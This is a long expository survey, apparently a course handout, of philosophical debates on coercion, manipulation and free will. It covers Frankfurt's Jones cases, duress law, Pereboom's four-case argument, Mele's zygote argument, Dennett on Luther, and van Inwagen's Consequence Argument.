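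In his 1973 essay, Frankfurt used "coercion" only for threats that the victim is unable to resist, arguing that coercion would not otherwise cancel moral responsibility. *Coercion* (2026), another handout from the same course, explains that for Frankfurt a man who gives up his wallet because it is sensible to do so has made a choice and remains responsible for it. He is a victim of coercion only if the threat arouses a desire that he can't control and would prefer not to act on. Frankfurt's example is a man with a pathological terror of bees. Someone tells him that a bee will sting him unless he does a certain thing. He may recognise that the sting would be the lesser evil and still be unable to resist his fear.

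Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt in making this a requirement, and it is odd to deny that an ordinary robber coerces his victim. But the man with the terror of bees is a much better example for the narrowing argument than the robber's victim. He acted, unlike the man who dropped the knife, and he may really have been unable to do anything else.

The threat in this example is also mild. A beekeeper would not be troubled by it, and she would still have a choice if she were threatened with fifty stings. The man's desire is irresistible because of his phobia, which the coercer exploited but did not create. Severe threats presumably make more people panic than mild ones do, so severity matters. But a coercer can make a threat more severe without making it irresistible, and vice versa.

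According to the handout, Frankfurt also thought that whether the pressure comes from a person makes no difference to the victim's freedom. A man at a fork in a path may take the right-hand branch because someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left, or because he can see that the snow is about to give way by itself. If the desire to live moves him irresistibly in both cases, he is no less free when a person creates the danger.

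### Three meanings of "I had no choice"

Sometimes "I had no choice" means no other act was possible. A prisoner in a locked cell may say he had no choice but to miss his daughter's wedding. More often it means no other act was acceptable, as when the woman in the street gives up her money. Mark Fowler, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this is what people usually mean when they talk about coercion. The victim can choose differently, but doing so would be contrary to practical reason. Sometimes it means the desire to comply was irresistible, as the man who is terrified of bees could say.

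Impossibility and irresistible desire can both amount to necessitation. A locked door can guarantee that a prisoner misses a wedding (though not what he does in his cell instead), and an irresistible desire can guarantee that a man does what someone demands. An alternative does not become impossible just because it is unacceptable. Calling it unacceptable implies that it was available to accept or reject. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature necessitated the woman's handing over her money, but they would also have necessitated her refusal if she had refused.

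Most threats seem to make refusal unacceptable rather than impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people respond to threats deliberately and rationally, and coercers often depend on this. A robber, for example, wants his victim to be calm enough to find her purse. People also defy threats, including threats of death. As with the school leavers, even if nearly everyone gave in, that would not show that they were unable to refuse. Experiments on obedience to authority found that people often comply under much less pressure.

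A harder case is a kidnapper who tells a mother to pay him £50 or he will kill her child. She doesn't panic, and nothing physically prevents her from refusing, but it is difficult to imagine her doing so. Perhaps she is as incapable of refusing as the man with the phobia. If so, her love for the child explains why, and the kidnapper has only made use of it. The same threat could fail against someone who did not care about the child.

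### Three threatened men

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt argued against the assumption that coercion excuses people by making them unable to do anything else. The different meanings of "no choice" make this assumption easy to accept. His target was the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently, which seems to gain support from the fact that we excuse victims of coercion.

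Frankfurt imagines that a man called Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a penalty unless he does it, and he does it. The penalty is so harsh that any reasonable person would submit. Frankfurt describes three versions of Jones and argues that whether he is responsible depends on what part the threat played in leading him to act.

In one version of the case, Jones is not reasonable. He always does what he has decided to do, whatever the consequences, and he ignores the threat. If he had decided on something else, the threat would not have stopped him. Frankfurt thinks that nobody has coerced this Jones and that he is fully responsible.

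In another of Frankfurt's cases, a threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets he had already decided to do what is demanded, and he does it purely out of fear. He would have done it whatever he had decided. He may be responsible for his earlier decision, but Frankfurt thinks he is not responsible for the act, because the decision played no part in bringing it about.

The remaining Jones takes the threat seriously, as a reasonable man would, and would have given in to it if necessary. But he already had enough reason to do what was demanded, and he does it for that reason alone. In practice it would be hard to know this about anyone, perhaps even oneself. Frankfurt says that if we did know it, we should hold Jones just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. In a similar example from Feinberg, a gunman demands money from Mother Teresa, who was about to give it to him anyway and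 isn't afraid of him.

Frankfurt concludes that a threat excuses someone only if it explains why he acted. Having no alternative because of a threat is not enough to excuse someone, since the reasonable Jones had none either and we would not excuse him.

Frankfurt himself raises the obvious objection that the reasonable Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. When Frankfurt calls the threat irresistible, he means that it would move any reasonable man, which makes defiance unacceptable rather than impossible. So the example does not show that a person can be responsible for an act he was unable to avoid. Frankfurt then replaces the threat with a hidden intervener, like the surgeon in Fischer's voting case, without trying to assess how strong the objection is. Most of the later debate has been about examples with such an intervener.

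His point about explanation does not depend on the change. It shows that we can't tell whether to excuse someone by looking only at the options a threat left him. The three men also heard the same threat and responded differently, so the threat by itself did not necessitate anything.

### Duress in criminal law

Courts have to decide when a threat excuses a crime. Suppose bank robbers get into a taxi and threaten to shoot the driver unless he drives them away. If he complies, his legal defence would be duress. It might succeed because he had no alternative, or because giving in was reasonable.

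The wording of the law can suggest both. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, allows the defence if a person of "reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation would have been "unable to resist". That last phrase seems to describe the man with the terror of bees. But he would probably lose his case, even though he really was unable to refuse, because a person of reasonable firmness would put up with the sting. The taxi driver was able to refuse, but he would probably win his case, even if he calmly considered refusing and decided that he would rather live.

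The law on murder is further evidence that reasonableness matters more than how frightening a threat is. In 1987 the House of Lords, then the highest court in England, confirmed that duress is no defence to murder. A threat of death is just as frightening when the demand is to kill someone as when it is to drive a car, but the law expects people to endure more before they kill. It would make little sense to expect this of people who could not have done otherwise.

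Hobbes insisted that acts done from fear are voluntary, but in *Leviathan* he wrote that a man who breaks the law in terror of immediate death is totally excused, since no law can oblige him to give up his own preservation. He added that such a law would not work anyway. The man would reason that he could gain time by breaking the law, since he would die at once if he refused and only later if he broke it. Hobbes excuses the man even though he pictures him thinking clearly.

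It is harder to say what makes giving in to a threat reasonable. One suggestion is that the victim must choose the lesser evil, so he may injure someone to avoid being killed but may not kill someone to avoid being injured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we don't accept this principle elsewhere, since nobody may take a stranger's spare kidney to save a life. Another suggestion is that some pressures are too much to ask anyone to bear. But the desire for fame, wealth or love can also put people under great pressure, and we rarely excuse those who harm others to get them.

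Courts also have to consider how their rulings will affect coercers. If the law excuses victims too readily, more of them will give in, and threats will become a more effective way to get crimes committed. If it excuses hardly anyone, threats may become less useful, but some frightened people will go to prison for doing what most of us would have done. This reasoning assumes that at least some victims can take the law into account when they decide, rather than acting in blind panic.

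Total panic can also excuse someone, and in that case the reason is that he was unable to do anything else. The common view of duress also fits some victims badly. Galoob and Sheley, in *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*, call it the "wrongful pressure" model, because it requires a wrongful threat that pressed the defendant into the crime. They contrast this with coercive control, a form of abuse in which one person pervasively regulates another's choices. A woman whose partner has decided for years whom she sees and what she spends may help him commit a crime because he tells her to, even if he makes no particular threat that day. Galoob and Sheley argue that she should have a defence if he has taken over her authority to decide what she does. A court that looked only for a threat, and asked whether a reasonable person would have given in to it, could miss most of what he had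 done to her.

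## Manipulation that changes what a person wants

A man who has run his partner's life for years may no longer need to threaten her, because she may want whatever he wants. Ruth's parents could have controlled her in the same way, by raising her to find nursing shameful. The college would still have held a place for her, and nobody would have stopped her from taking it, but she would have turned it down.

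Michael Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, distinguishes influences that change a person's options from those that change what he calls motivational elements, the preferences, desires, values and habits of responding to reasons that people bring to a decision. A robber changes his victim's options and relies on her already wanting to live. A manipulator can leave her options as they are and change which of them she will take. Rational persuasion can do that too, but Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, and remarks that it seems morally suspect in a way persuasion does not.

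Most manipulation is small in scale, such as a salesman's flattery, but philosophers of free will usually imagine something far more thorough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* calls this global manipulation, and raises the possibility that if it takes away all of a victim's free will, ordinary manipulation takes away a little. Few people have looked into this possibility. The inference has the same weakness as the one from extreme to ordinary pressure.

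The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane called the thorough kind of manipulation "covert nonconstraining control". De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* explains that the victim does what he wants and intends to do, but a controller has arranged for him to want and intend only what the controller planned. The control is nonconstraining because nothing blocks or frightens him, and covert because he doesn't know about it. This suits the narrowing argument much better than a robbery does, because a robbery victim still wants to keep her money and might decide to risk refusing, while a victim of covert control feels no pull towards any other course and has no reason to think there is anything to resist.

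### Four ways to make a murderer

Derk Pereboom built the best-known argument from such cases. He thinks nobody has the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out the 2014 version of the argument. In it, Professor Plum decides to kill White for his own advantage, and Pereboom tells the story four times, each time with a different history behind the decision.

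In every version, Plum meets the conditions for free action that prominent compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, and he doesn't act from an irresistible desire. He wants to have the desire he acts on. He would have decided against the murder if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He also understands moral reasons and often acts on them, especially when he has little to gain by ignoring them.

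- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that this will inevitably lead him to decide on murder, which he would not otherwise have done.
- **Case 2.** The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time. They intended that, in exactly the circumstances he now faces, his own deliberation would lead him to kill White.
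- **Case 3.** Plum's community trained him to reason in this way, and finished before he was able to prevent or alter the training. The character it gave him, together with his present circumstances, determines his decision.
- **Case 4.** Plum had a normal upbringing in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. He reasons just as he does in the other cases.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame in Case 1. He then argues that it would be unprincipled to blame Plum in Case 2 merely because more time passed between the scientists' work and the murder. He also finds no relevant difference between the scientists' programming in Case 2 and the community's training in Case 3, or between that training and the ordinary determinism of Case 4. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in Case 4, and neither does anyone else in a deterministic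 world. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

Case 1 was more extreme in Pereboom's 2001 version, where the scientists produced all of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, objected that Plum and the scientists can't both be in charge of his reasoning. If Plum is in charge, the manipulation is harmless and he may well be responsible. If the scientists are in charge, he isn't regulating his own behaviour, so he doesn't meet the compatibilists' conditions after all.

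The single button press is meant to avoid this. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, compares it to bad news or a disgusting smell, which can make people behave worse without turning them into puppets. He also adds figures to show that Plum's egoism is not irresistible. The scientists induce 15 units of egoism, which is the least that will cause the murder and the most their equipment can produce. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, the murder would have required 16 units, and he would have spared White. But he received no pay rise, so 15 units guarantee the killing.

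These figures show that a resistible influence can be part of what necessitates an act, provided the rest of the circumstances are exactly right. The case of the man with the terror of bees could not show this, because his fear necessitated what he did by being irresistible. Plum would have resisted the influence on him on a slightly better day, but it still settles what he does in his actual circumstances.

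### The upbringing case

Of the manipulation cases, Case 3 is the closest to ordinary life. Plum's community encourages self-interest and violence more than ours does, although its training includes some morality. Demetriou summarises the earlier version of the case as rigorous training by overbearing parents, and she reports that Pereboom expects people to find Plum responsible in it at first. Most of us also hold adults responsible despite harsh or amoral childhoods, though we may blame them less. Readers who excuse Plum in Case 3 do so mainly because they have just excused him in Case 2.

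In Case 3, Pereboom stipulates that Plum's upbringing was so strict that it left him only one thing to do. He is entitled to stipulate this, since he wants to know whether Plum would deserve blame if it were true. But he offers no evidence that any real training has this effect. So although the case resembles the narrowing argument, it doesn't support the argument's third premise, that nothing stops the narrowing before only one option is left.

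Within the story, Plum's training guarantees the murder only in combination with his circumstances. It made him an egoist who responds to moral reasons when little is at stake. A hundred children could go through the same programme and grow up greedy but never kill anyone, because they never meet anyone whose death would profit them as much as White's would profit Plum.

It also matters what the training was for. In Case 2 the scientists intended this murder, while in Case 3 nobody seems to have intended White's murder. And although Plum couldn't have altered his training as a child, he presumably had years as an adult to notice what he was like. A compatibilist could blame him for not using them. Pereboom can reply that if determinism is true, earlier causes also settled whether Plum ever questioned his character. That reply may be correct, but it relies on determinism in general rather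 than on Plum's strict upbringing.

Critics have objected most to the step to Case 4, where nobody has trained or programmed Plum to be an egoist. Pereboom replies that we would still excuse Plum in Cases 1 and 2 if his brain states came from a machine that had sprung into existence with no designer. In a commentary for the IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher doubts that this answers the objection. He finds it very difficult to imagine discovering such a machine without concluding that somebody had put it there. We may also excuse Plum because the machine would be a freakish cause of behaviour, unlike ordinary causes in a deterministic world.

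### The zygote argument

Alfred Mele's argument, which he published in 2006, gets by with a single story. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows both its laws and its present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She therefore assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, having worked out that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, is sane, rational and unusually self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over, judges that the act Diana planned is the best thing to do, and does it. Cyr, in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

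1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. Ordinary zygotes in a deterministic universe have a different origin from Ernie's, but the difference does not matter to whether the people they grow into are free or responsible.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. The second is plausible because Diana does nothing to Ernie once he exists. If the same atoms had come together in Mary in the usual way, the same man would have led the same life. The first premise is only a judgement about the story. Mele himself says that he finds it somewhat persuasive, but not enough to accept it, and that he is agnostic about both the premise and compatibilism.

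Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, thinks the story tells us more about whether Ernie could have acted differently than about whether he deserves blame. In his version, Ernie is torn between lying and telling the truth, and Diana badly needs him to lie. She claims to have left the choice to him, yet she waits calmly while he decides. Todd argues that if Ernie could tell the truth, she ought to be nervous. He thinks her calm is good evidence that Ernie has no freedom to do otherwise, though it isn't what takes that freedom away, since Ernie would be no freer if she forgot her calculations and began to worry. A compatibilist will answer that a person may be able to do something he is certain not to do.

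Perhaps no one could be as sure as Diana. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws like ours, and that the manipulation argument wrongly assumes it does. De Marco and Cyr point out that a less reliable Diana might be enough for the argument. Many people would presumably still want to excuse Ernie if her forecast had been only very likely to come true.

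### Holding the victim responsible

Michael McKenna divides the replies into hard-line and soft-line. Hard-liners accept that manipulation is no different from determinism and conclude that the manipulated person may be responsible.

McKenna reaches this position by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Someone with an open mind about free will doesn't yet know whether this Plum deserves blame. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it isn't clear that Plum is blameless in Case 1 either, however sinister the button may seem. Pereboom objects that an undecided person shouldn't treat the question as closed. If she is still inquiring, she should let the button case affect what she thinks about Case 4. That seems right, but it gives her no reason to trust her reaction to the button over her reaction to ordinary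 people. Pereboom admits that no one is forced to accept his argument, and that a compatibilist with different intuitions is not irrational.

The hard line is most uncomfortable to accept in cases such as Mele's Sweet Sally. Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, a murderer who worked for years to become wholehearted about cruelty. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon.

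Harry Frankfurt holds that the origin of a person's motives makes no difference to how freely he acts. If so, Sally is as responsible for killing George as Chuck is for the murder he committed. McKenna agrees that they are equally responsible for the killings, but adds that Chuck is also responsible for becoming cruel. Defenders of the hard line point to religious converts and new parents, who sometimes report that their values changed suddenly without their choosing or foreseeing it. We still hold them responsible. But few of us know of a change as complete as Sally's, or of one that someone else brought about overnight.

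Todd thinks it implausible that the neuroscientists' mistreatment of Plum could have no bearing on what he deserves, and he calls this result a cost of compatibilism. McKenna concedes that compatibilists will struggle to give a positive argument for their verdict on these cases. Some defenders of the hard line therefore say that the victim is responsible but less blameworthy than usual. Todd replies that if Ernie deserves even slightly less blame because of Diana, and Diana makes no relevant difference, then everyone in a deterministic world deserves slightly less blame, which he thinks compatibilists cannot allow. Other philosophers reply that they can. A compatibilist could believe that determinism is a reason for milder punishment without believing that it abolishes guilt.

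### Finding a difference

Those who take the soft line agree that the manipulated person is not responsible, or not fully, but deny that determinism puts everyone in the same position. They disagree about what the difference is. De Marco and Cyr (2024) sort these views into two families in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*.

On bypassing views, Sally's new values bypassed her ability to examine a value and decide whether to keep it, whereas Chuck used that ability to shape his own values, with horrible results. This explains very well why people judge the two differently. It also lets a compatibilist distinguish Sally's case from ordinary life, where most values are not surgically implanted overnight.

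Bypassing can't always excuse people, though. Mele describes Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months and gives in to an occasional urge. Suppose a manipulator starts flashing subliminal messages that give Carl one extra urge a day, and he yields to about one in twenty of these extra urges. Carl could have resisted each time, and it would be odd if his responsibility for eating a biscuit depended on whether the urge was his own. Defenders of bypassing views therefore need to explain how much bypassing it takes to excuse someone.

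Ernie is a worse problem for them. Diana did all her work before he had any abilities to bypass, so on their view he is as responsible as anyone else, and those who defend that verdict must again take the hard line. Upbringing falls between the cases of Sally and Ernie, because a small child has some ability to question what adults teach, but not much. If training a child before she can judge for herself counts as bypassing, almost every childhood involves a great deal of it, but if it doesn't count, the view gives no reason to excuse Plum in Case 3.

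On manipulator-focused views, Sally and Ernie lack responsibility because they carried out somebody else's plan, whereas nobody planned what an ordinary person in a deterministic world does. This explains Ernie's case well, but Natalie's is harder to explain. She was as sweet as Sally had been until an electromagnetic storm left her with the same murderous values. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably want to excuse Natalie too, even though nobody manipulated her.

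So each family of views can handle the case that is a problem for the other. The two can be combined, but critics of the soft line expect that for any condition a compatibilist adds, someone will describe a manipulated person who meets it.

### Education and indoctrination

Garnett's account also depends on the manipulator, but he uses it to explain a loss of freedom and leaves responsibility aside. By freedom he means social autonomy, or not being subject to other people's wills. In his view, I am not subject to your will if I could understand what you are trying to get me to do and how, and would not reject your intention if I knew about it. Influence alone doesn't take away social autonomy, or parents and teachers would deprive everyone of it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist is not subject to the hypnotist's will, even though hypnosis is not a rational method, but a religious fundamentalist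 may be subject to the will of someone who forces him to listen to good atheist arguments.

Subjection comes in degrees, and Garnett thinks the degree depends on how strongly the person would reject the influence, how much it raises the chance of the intended act, and how specific the intention was. He applies this to two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High instils a fixed set of beliefs that its pupils will never question. Enlightened College teaches its beliefs provisionally and trains pupils to criticise them. Children have no say in how either school shapes them, but the teachers at Enlightened College intend only that their pupils believe whatever turns out to be true, and they can't reliably predict what any pupil will end up believing, so its graduates are much less subject to their teachers' wills.

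This account describes a worrying upbringing better than the narrowing argument does. If Ruth's parents raised her chance of joining the firm from 0.40 to 0.999 by methods she would reject if she understood them, they have done almost all the damage they could do to her social autonomy. Necessitating her choice would raise that chance by only another 0.001. The account also distinguishes Plum's upbringing from his programming, because a community that wants its children to be selfish has a much vaguer aim than scientists who want White dead.

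Garnett denies that the damage consists of lost options. Gideon Yaffe argues that a manipulator limits her victim's options in a way that blind causes do not, because she makes it less likely that the victim will develop other motives. Garnett agrees about the likelihood but replies that an option is something a person can choose, and people don't normally choose their motives. Ruth's upbringing may have made it very unlikely that she would grow up wanting to be a nurse, but it doesn't follow that wanting to be a nurse was ever one of her options.

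One difficulty for Garnett's account is that it implies Natalie has lost no social autonomy, because no one was trying to turn her into a killer. It also implies that a teacher who put a device in his pupils' brains to generate beliefs at random would leave them largely independent of his will. Garnett accepts this result and says that such pupils lack rationality, which is a separate problem. He does not think that responsibility requires social autonomy, so he proposes that compatibilists admit that Diana makes Ernie less free and still hold that Ernie may deserve blame. This explains why Ernie's situation seems so wrong, which makes the hard line easier to accept, but it gives people who felt sure that Ernie was blameless no reason to change their minds.

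### Whether manipulation or determinism does the work

In 2005 Mele published a small change to Case 2, which Kristin Mickelson quotes in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017). The scientists' program works as before, except that every few seconds it has a tiny chance of incapacitating Plum. It never does, and he kills White on schedule. Mele thinks that if Plum was not responsible in the original case, this addition can't make him responsible.

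Earlier conditions no longer necessitate the murder, and may not even make it close to certain. If Plum had a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing every five seconds, and the murder came forty years after the programming, he would have only about a 78% chance of reaching it without collapsing. But collapsing is no more in his power than being struck by lightning, so it is not what philosophers of free will call a robust alternative, meaning one within his own control. The scientists have left him only one thing to do without necessitating that he does it, and the fourth premise of the narrowing argument rules out that combination.

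Mele's change also weakens Pereboom's explanation, because if we excuse Plum just as readily when his decision is not determined, determinism may not have been our reason for excusing him when it was. Manipulation is the obvious alternative, but it is absent from Case 4. Mickelson describes another possible reason, that nobody creates himself from nothing, so everyone's starting character is a matter of luck. If that is the reason, nobody has free will whether or not determinism is true.

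None of this proves that determinism leaves responsibility intact, since manipulation and determinism could each excuse a person independently. But incompatibilists use manipulation cases to persuade people who are not already worried about determinism, and Stephen Kearns poses a dilemma for them. If the manipulation is what removes Ernie's responsibility, ordinary people in a deterministic world differ from him in a way that matters. If it is not, incompatibilists should be able to find determined people who seem blameless without any manipulation, and Kearns doubts that such cases produce the same reaction.

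A libertarian might answer the dilemma by saying that Plum's possible collapse is the wrong sort of indeterminism, and that a real chance of sparing White would restore his freedom. Neal Tognazzini doubts that this should satisfy libertarians. In a remark that Cyr quotes, he says they worried not just that manipulation guarantees the act, but that the victim's actions and values seem to be at the mercy of someone or something else, and this would be so "even if the manipulator only made the action 99 percent probable". Cyr goes further and describes an Ernie who meets the libertarians' own conditions for freedom.

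If Tognazzini is right, a libertarian can object to what Ruth's parents did even when her chance of joining the firm is well below 1. But a high chance isn't enough by itself to justify the objection. Garnett points out that when morality, self-interest and inclination all favour the same act, a person is extremely likely to do it, and it would be absurd if having such good reasons made her unfree. The witness who is 99.9% likely to tell the truth may be in that position. If she is free and a manipulated person with the same odds is not, the difference must lie in how each came to have those odds.

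## When character leaves only one thing a person can do

An honest witness may be almost certain to tell the truth even though nobody has coerced or manipulated her. Some people even seem unable to act against what they care about. One act can then look unavoidable without anyone having hidden a letter or tampered with a brain.

The most famous example is Martin Luther. In 1521 an imperial assembly in the German city of Worms demanded that he take back his writings against the Church. He refused, and according to tradition he said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." Heretics could be burned, so all the pressure on him was to recant. If anything left him with only one answer, it was his conscience.

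The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed Luther in *Elbow Room* (1984) and offered himself as another example. He said he could not torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars. Matheson (2017) explains in *Alternative Possibilities, Volitional Necessities, and Character Setting* that Dennett accepted he would probably do it if space pirates were going to destroy the world unless he did. His claim was only about the ordinary offer, where nothing is at stake except the money.

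Dennett's character rules out one act and leaves him free to do almost anything else. Luther's character left him a single answer only because the assembly had asked him a question with two possible answers. Even then, he could presumably have refused at greater length or in a different tone. So character usually removes particular options, and it leaves a single one only when circumstances have already removed most of the others.

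### Volitional necessity and moral incapacity

Harry Frankfurt calls Luther's condition volitional necessity. A person in this condition can't bring himself to will anything else because of what he cares about, and he endorses this inability.

Frankfurt (2005) takes an example from David Hume, who thought it was not contrary to reason for a man to let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic. But we would call anyone who had it crazy, because he is ready to make a choice we could not bring ourselves to make. A sane person may have the strength and skill to do the terrible thing and still be unable to will it. Frankfurt calls such acts unthinkable, and says they are not among the person's genuine options. He adds that if someone had to deliberate before deciding to spare the world rather than his finger, this would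 show that something was wrong with him.

"Unthinkable" is a slightly misleading word. Matheson points out that people with intrusive thoughts can vividly imagine doing things they would never do.

Many of these necessities come from love, which Frankfurt says we can't start or stop at will. The mother who can't refuse to pay her child's kidnapper may be an example.

An unwilling addict can't help what he does either, but his craving moves him even though he wants it not to. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt's example, says that the addict is not morally responsible for taking the drug and also lacks a kind of internal freedom. Luther's conviction did not move him against his will in this way, and he would presumably have been horrified to find himself recanting. Frankfurt thinks that someone wholehearted in both what he does and what he wants has "as much freedom as it is possible for us even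 to conceive".

In *Moral Incapacity*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1993) discussed a related idea, that people can be unable to do something because of their moral character. According to Clark (1999), in *Moral Incapacity and Deliberation*, Williams used deliberation to distinguish this from psychological incapacity. A man who is terrified of heights may discover that he can't walk along a ledge, whether or not he thinks he should. A man who says he can't betray a friend has typically thought about what the betrayal would involve and concluded that he can't do it. His "I can't" is a decision as well as a fact about him. On this distinction, Luke's inability to leave his house is psychological and Luther's is moral.

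Frankfurt's idea is broader than Williams's. Frankfurt allows that a person may deliberate, judge an act appropriate or even required, and then find that he can't go through with it.

Clark mentions scepticism about whether people like Luther are incapable of acting differently, and the doubt is reasonable. Luther did not try to recant and find that he couldn't, and "I can do no other" may have meant only that every alternative was unacceptable, as it usually does when someone gives in to a robber. It is also hard to see how anyone could test for such an incapacity. If Dennett gave way when the offer rose to a million dollars, that would not show that he could have accepted a thousand.

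### Dennett's argument

Dennett thought that Luther was not trying to escape responsibility when he said he could do no other. Those who admire Luther's refusal give him credit for it, and those who think it was a disaster blame him, without first finding out whether he could have recanted. Matheson sets out the argument that Dennett built on this:

1. People are morally responsible for acts that come from volitional necessities.
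2. If moral responsibility requires alternatives, people are not responsible for those acts.
3. So moral responsibility does not require alternatives.
4. Moral responsibility requires free will.
5. So free will does not require alternatives.

An alternative here is something the person had the power to do in exactly the same situation, with the same past and the same laws of nature. Luther would have acted differently if he had believed different things, and Dennett would have if the pirates had turned up, but neither action is an alternative in this sense.

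Frankfurt's own case against the need for alternatives depends on a hidden intervener, and Matheson thinks the versions that escape the standard objections have become so complicated that readers no longer know what to think about them. Dennett's cases need no intervener, but they do require that Luther really couldn't have recanted. A libertarian can reject the first step by denying this, or by saying that Luther was not responsible, though few people would find the second reply easy to believe. Most libertarians who have answered Dennett reject the second step instead. They say that Luther could be responsible without alternatives at Worms if earlier free choices had made him the man he was.

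If Dennett is right, having only one option is not enough to excuse someone. Anyone who objects to what Ruth's parents did would then need to object to how they removed her options, since a person can lose options in ways that nobody regrets.

### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen, who did much to make incompatibilism respectable again, thinks libertarians should usually say that people with settled minds could not have acted otherwise, though one might expect libertarians to insist that Luther could have recanted. His reasons grew out of the Consequence Argument, his best-known argument for incompatibilism.

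Van Inwagen's *Thinking about Free Will* illustrates its central idea with a prisoner in a deterministic world who is going to stay in her cell. If she were able to escape, she would be able to bring about a future in which the present does not follow on from the past, the past was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or the laws of nature are different. She can't bring about any of these futures, so she isn't able to escape.

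The formal version needs some symbols. Let □p mean that p is true in all possible circumstances, and let p → q mean that if p is true, so is q. Let Np mean that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. The argument then uses two rules:

- Rule Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Rule Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Rule Alpha means that nobody has a choice about necessary truths. Rule Beta implies, for example, that if nobody had any choice about whether a volcano erupted, or about the fact that the village would be buried if it did, then nobody had any choice about whether the village was buried.

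Now let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, let L be all the laws of nature together, and let P be any truth at all, such as that the man in Steward's example stole his neighbour's car. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, give the argument as follows:

1. □((P₀ & L) → P), which follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)), which is the same claim rearranged.
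3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), from 2 by Rule Alpha.
4. NP₀, because no one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Rule Beta.
6. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Rule Beta.

If determinism is true, therefore, nobody ever had a choice about whether the man stole the car, and that includes the man.

Some compatibilists attack the premises about the past and the laws. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of van Inwagen's essays defends David Lewis's view that people in a deterministic world can do things they don't do. On this view, if a man who kept his hand down had raised it, a law of nature would have been broken a moment earlier. But raising his hand would not itself have broken the law or caused the breach, so he needs no power to work miracles. Van Inwagen finds the ability to do something that would require an earlier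 miracle just as incredible as the ability to work one.

Others attack Rule Beta. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample about a coin that someone could have tossed but didn't. Nobody could have made sure it landed heads, so nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, and the same goes for tails. Rules Alpha and Beta together imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But the person who could have tossed it did have a choice about that. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the rule by changing what "having a choice" means in it.

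### Van Inwagen on how rarely people can do otherwise

Van Inwagen's doubts began with a passage about upbringing in his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He had imagined a psychological law that nobody who receives a certain kind of moral training in early childhood ever spreads lying rumours about colleagues to advance their career. He had asked why such people never spread rumours if they are free to, and answered that perhaps they are the ones who see the point of not doing it. He later decided that this answer was too easy, and came to think that a person who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason at all to do another is not able to do the other.

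He argued for this in a 1989 paper, "When Is the Will Free?", using a version of Rule Beta about one person at one time. Let Nx,p mean that p is true and person x now has no choice about whether it is. Fischer and Ravizza call the new rule Beta-prime:

- From Nx,p and Nx,(p → q), infer Nx,q.

Van Inwagen first applies the rule to acts that a person thinks are morally indefensible. Suppose he could slander a colleague to keep him from chairing the tenure committee. He now has no choice about regarding this as indefensible. He also has no choice about the fact that if he regards it as indefensible, he is not going to do it. By Beta-prime, he now has no choice about the fact that he is not going to do it.

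The obvious objection is that people often do things they regard as indefensible. Van Inwagen therefore adds the conditions that the person has all the relevant information he can get, has no desire at all to do the thing, and sees no objection to not doing it. Van Inwagen thinks it is a necessary truth that a person who meets these conditions won't do it, and nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.

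He gives a similar argument about unopposed desire. A man called Nightingale is anxiously waiting for a telephone call when the telephone rings. He wants very much to answer it and has no desire not to. He has no choice at that moment about what he wants, or about the fact that someone who wants only to answer will answer, so he cannot let it ring.

Van Inwagen's argument about doing the obvious thing applies to most of life. Someone hears the telephone and answers it without thinking, having no reason to ignore it or even to consider ignoring it. Van Inwagen concludes that this person could not have let it ring. People get dressed, drive to work and answer questions in much the same way, so on his view they can rarely do anything except what they do, even if determinism is false. Fischer and Ravizza call this position restrictivism.

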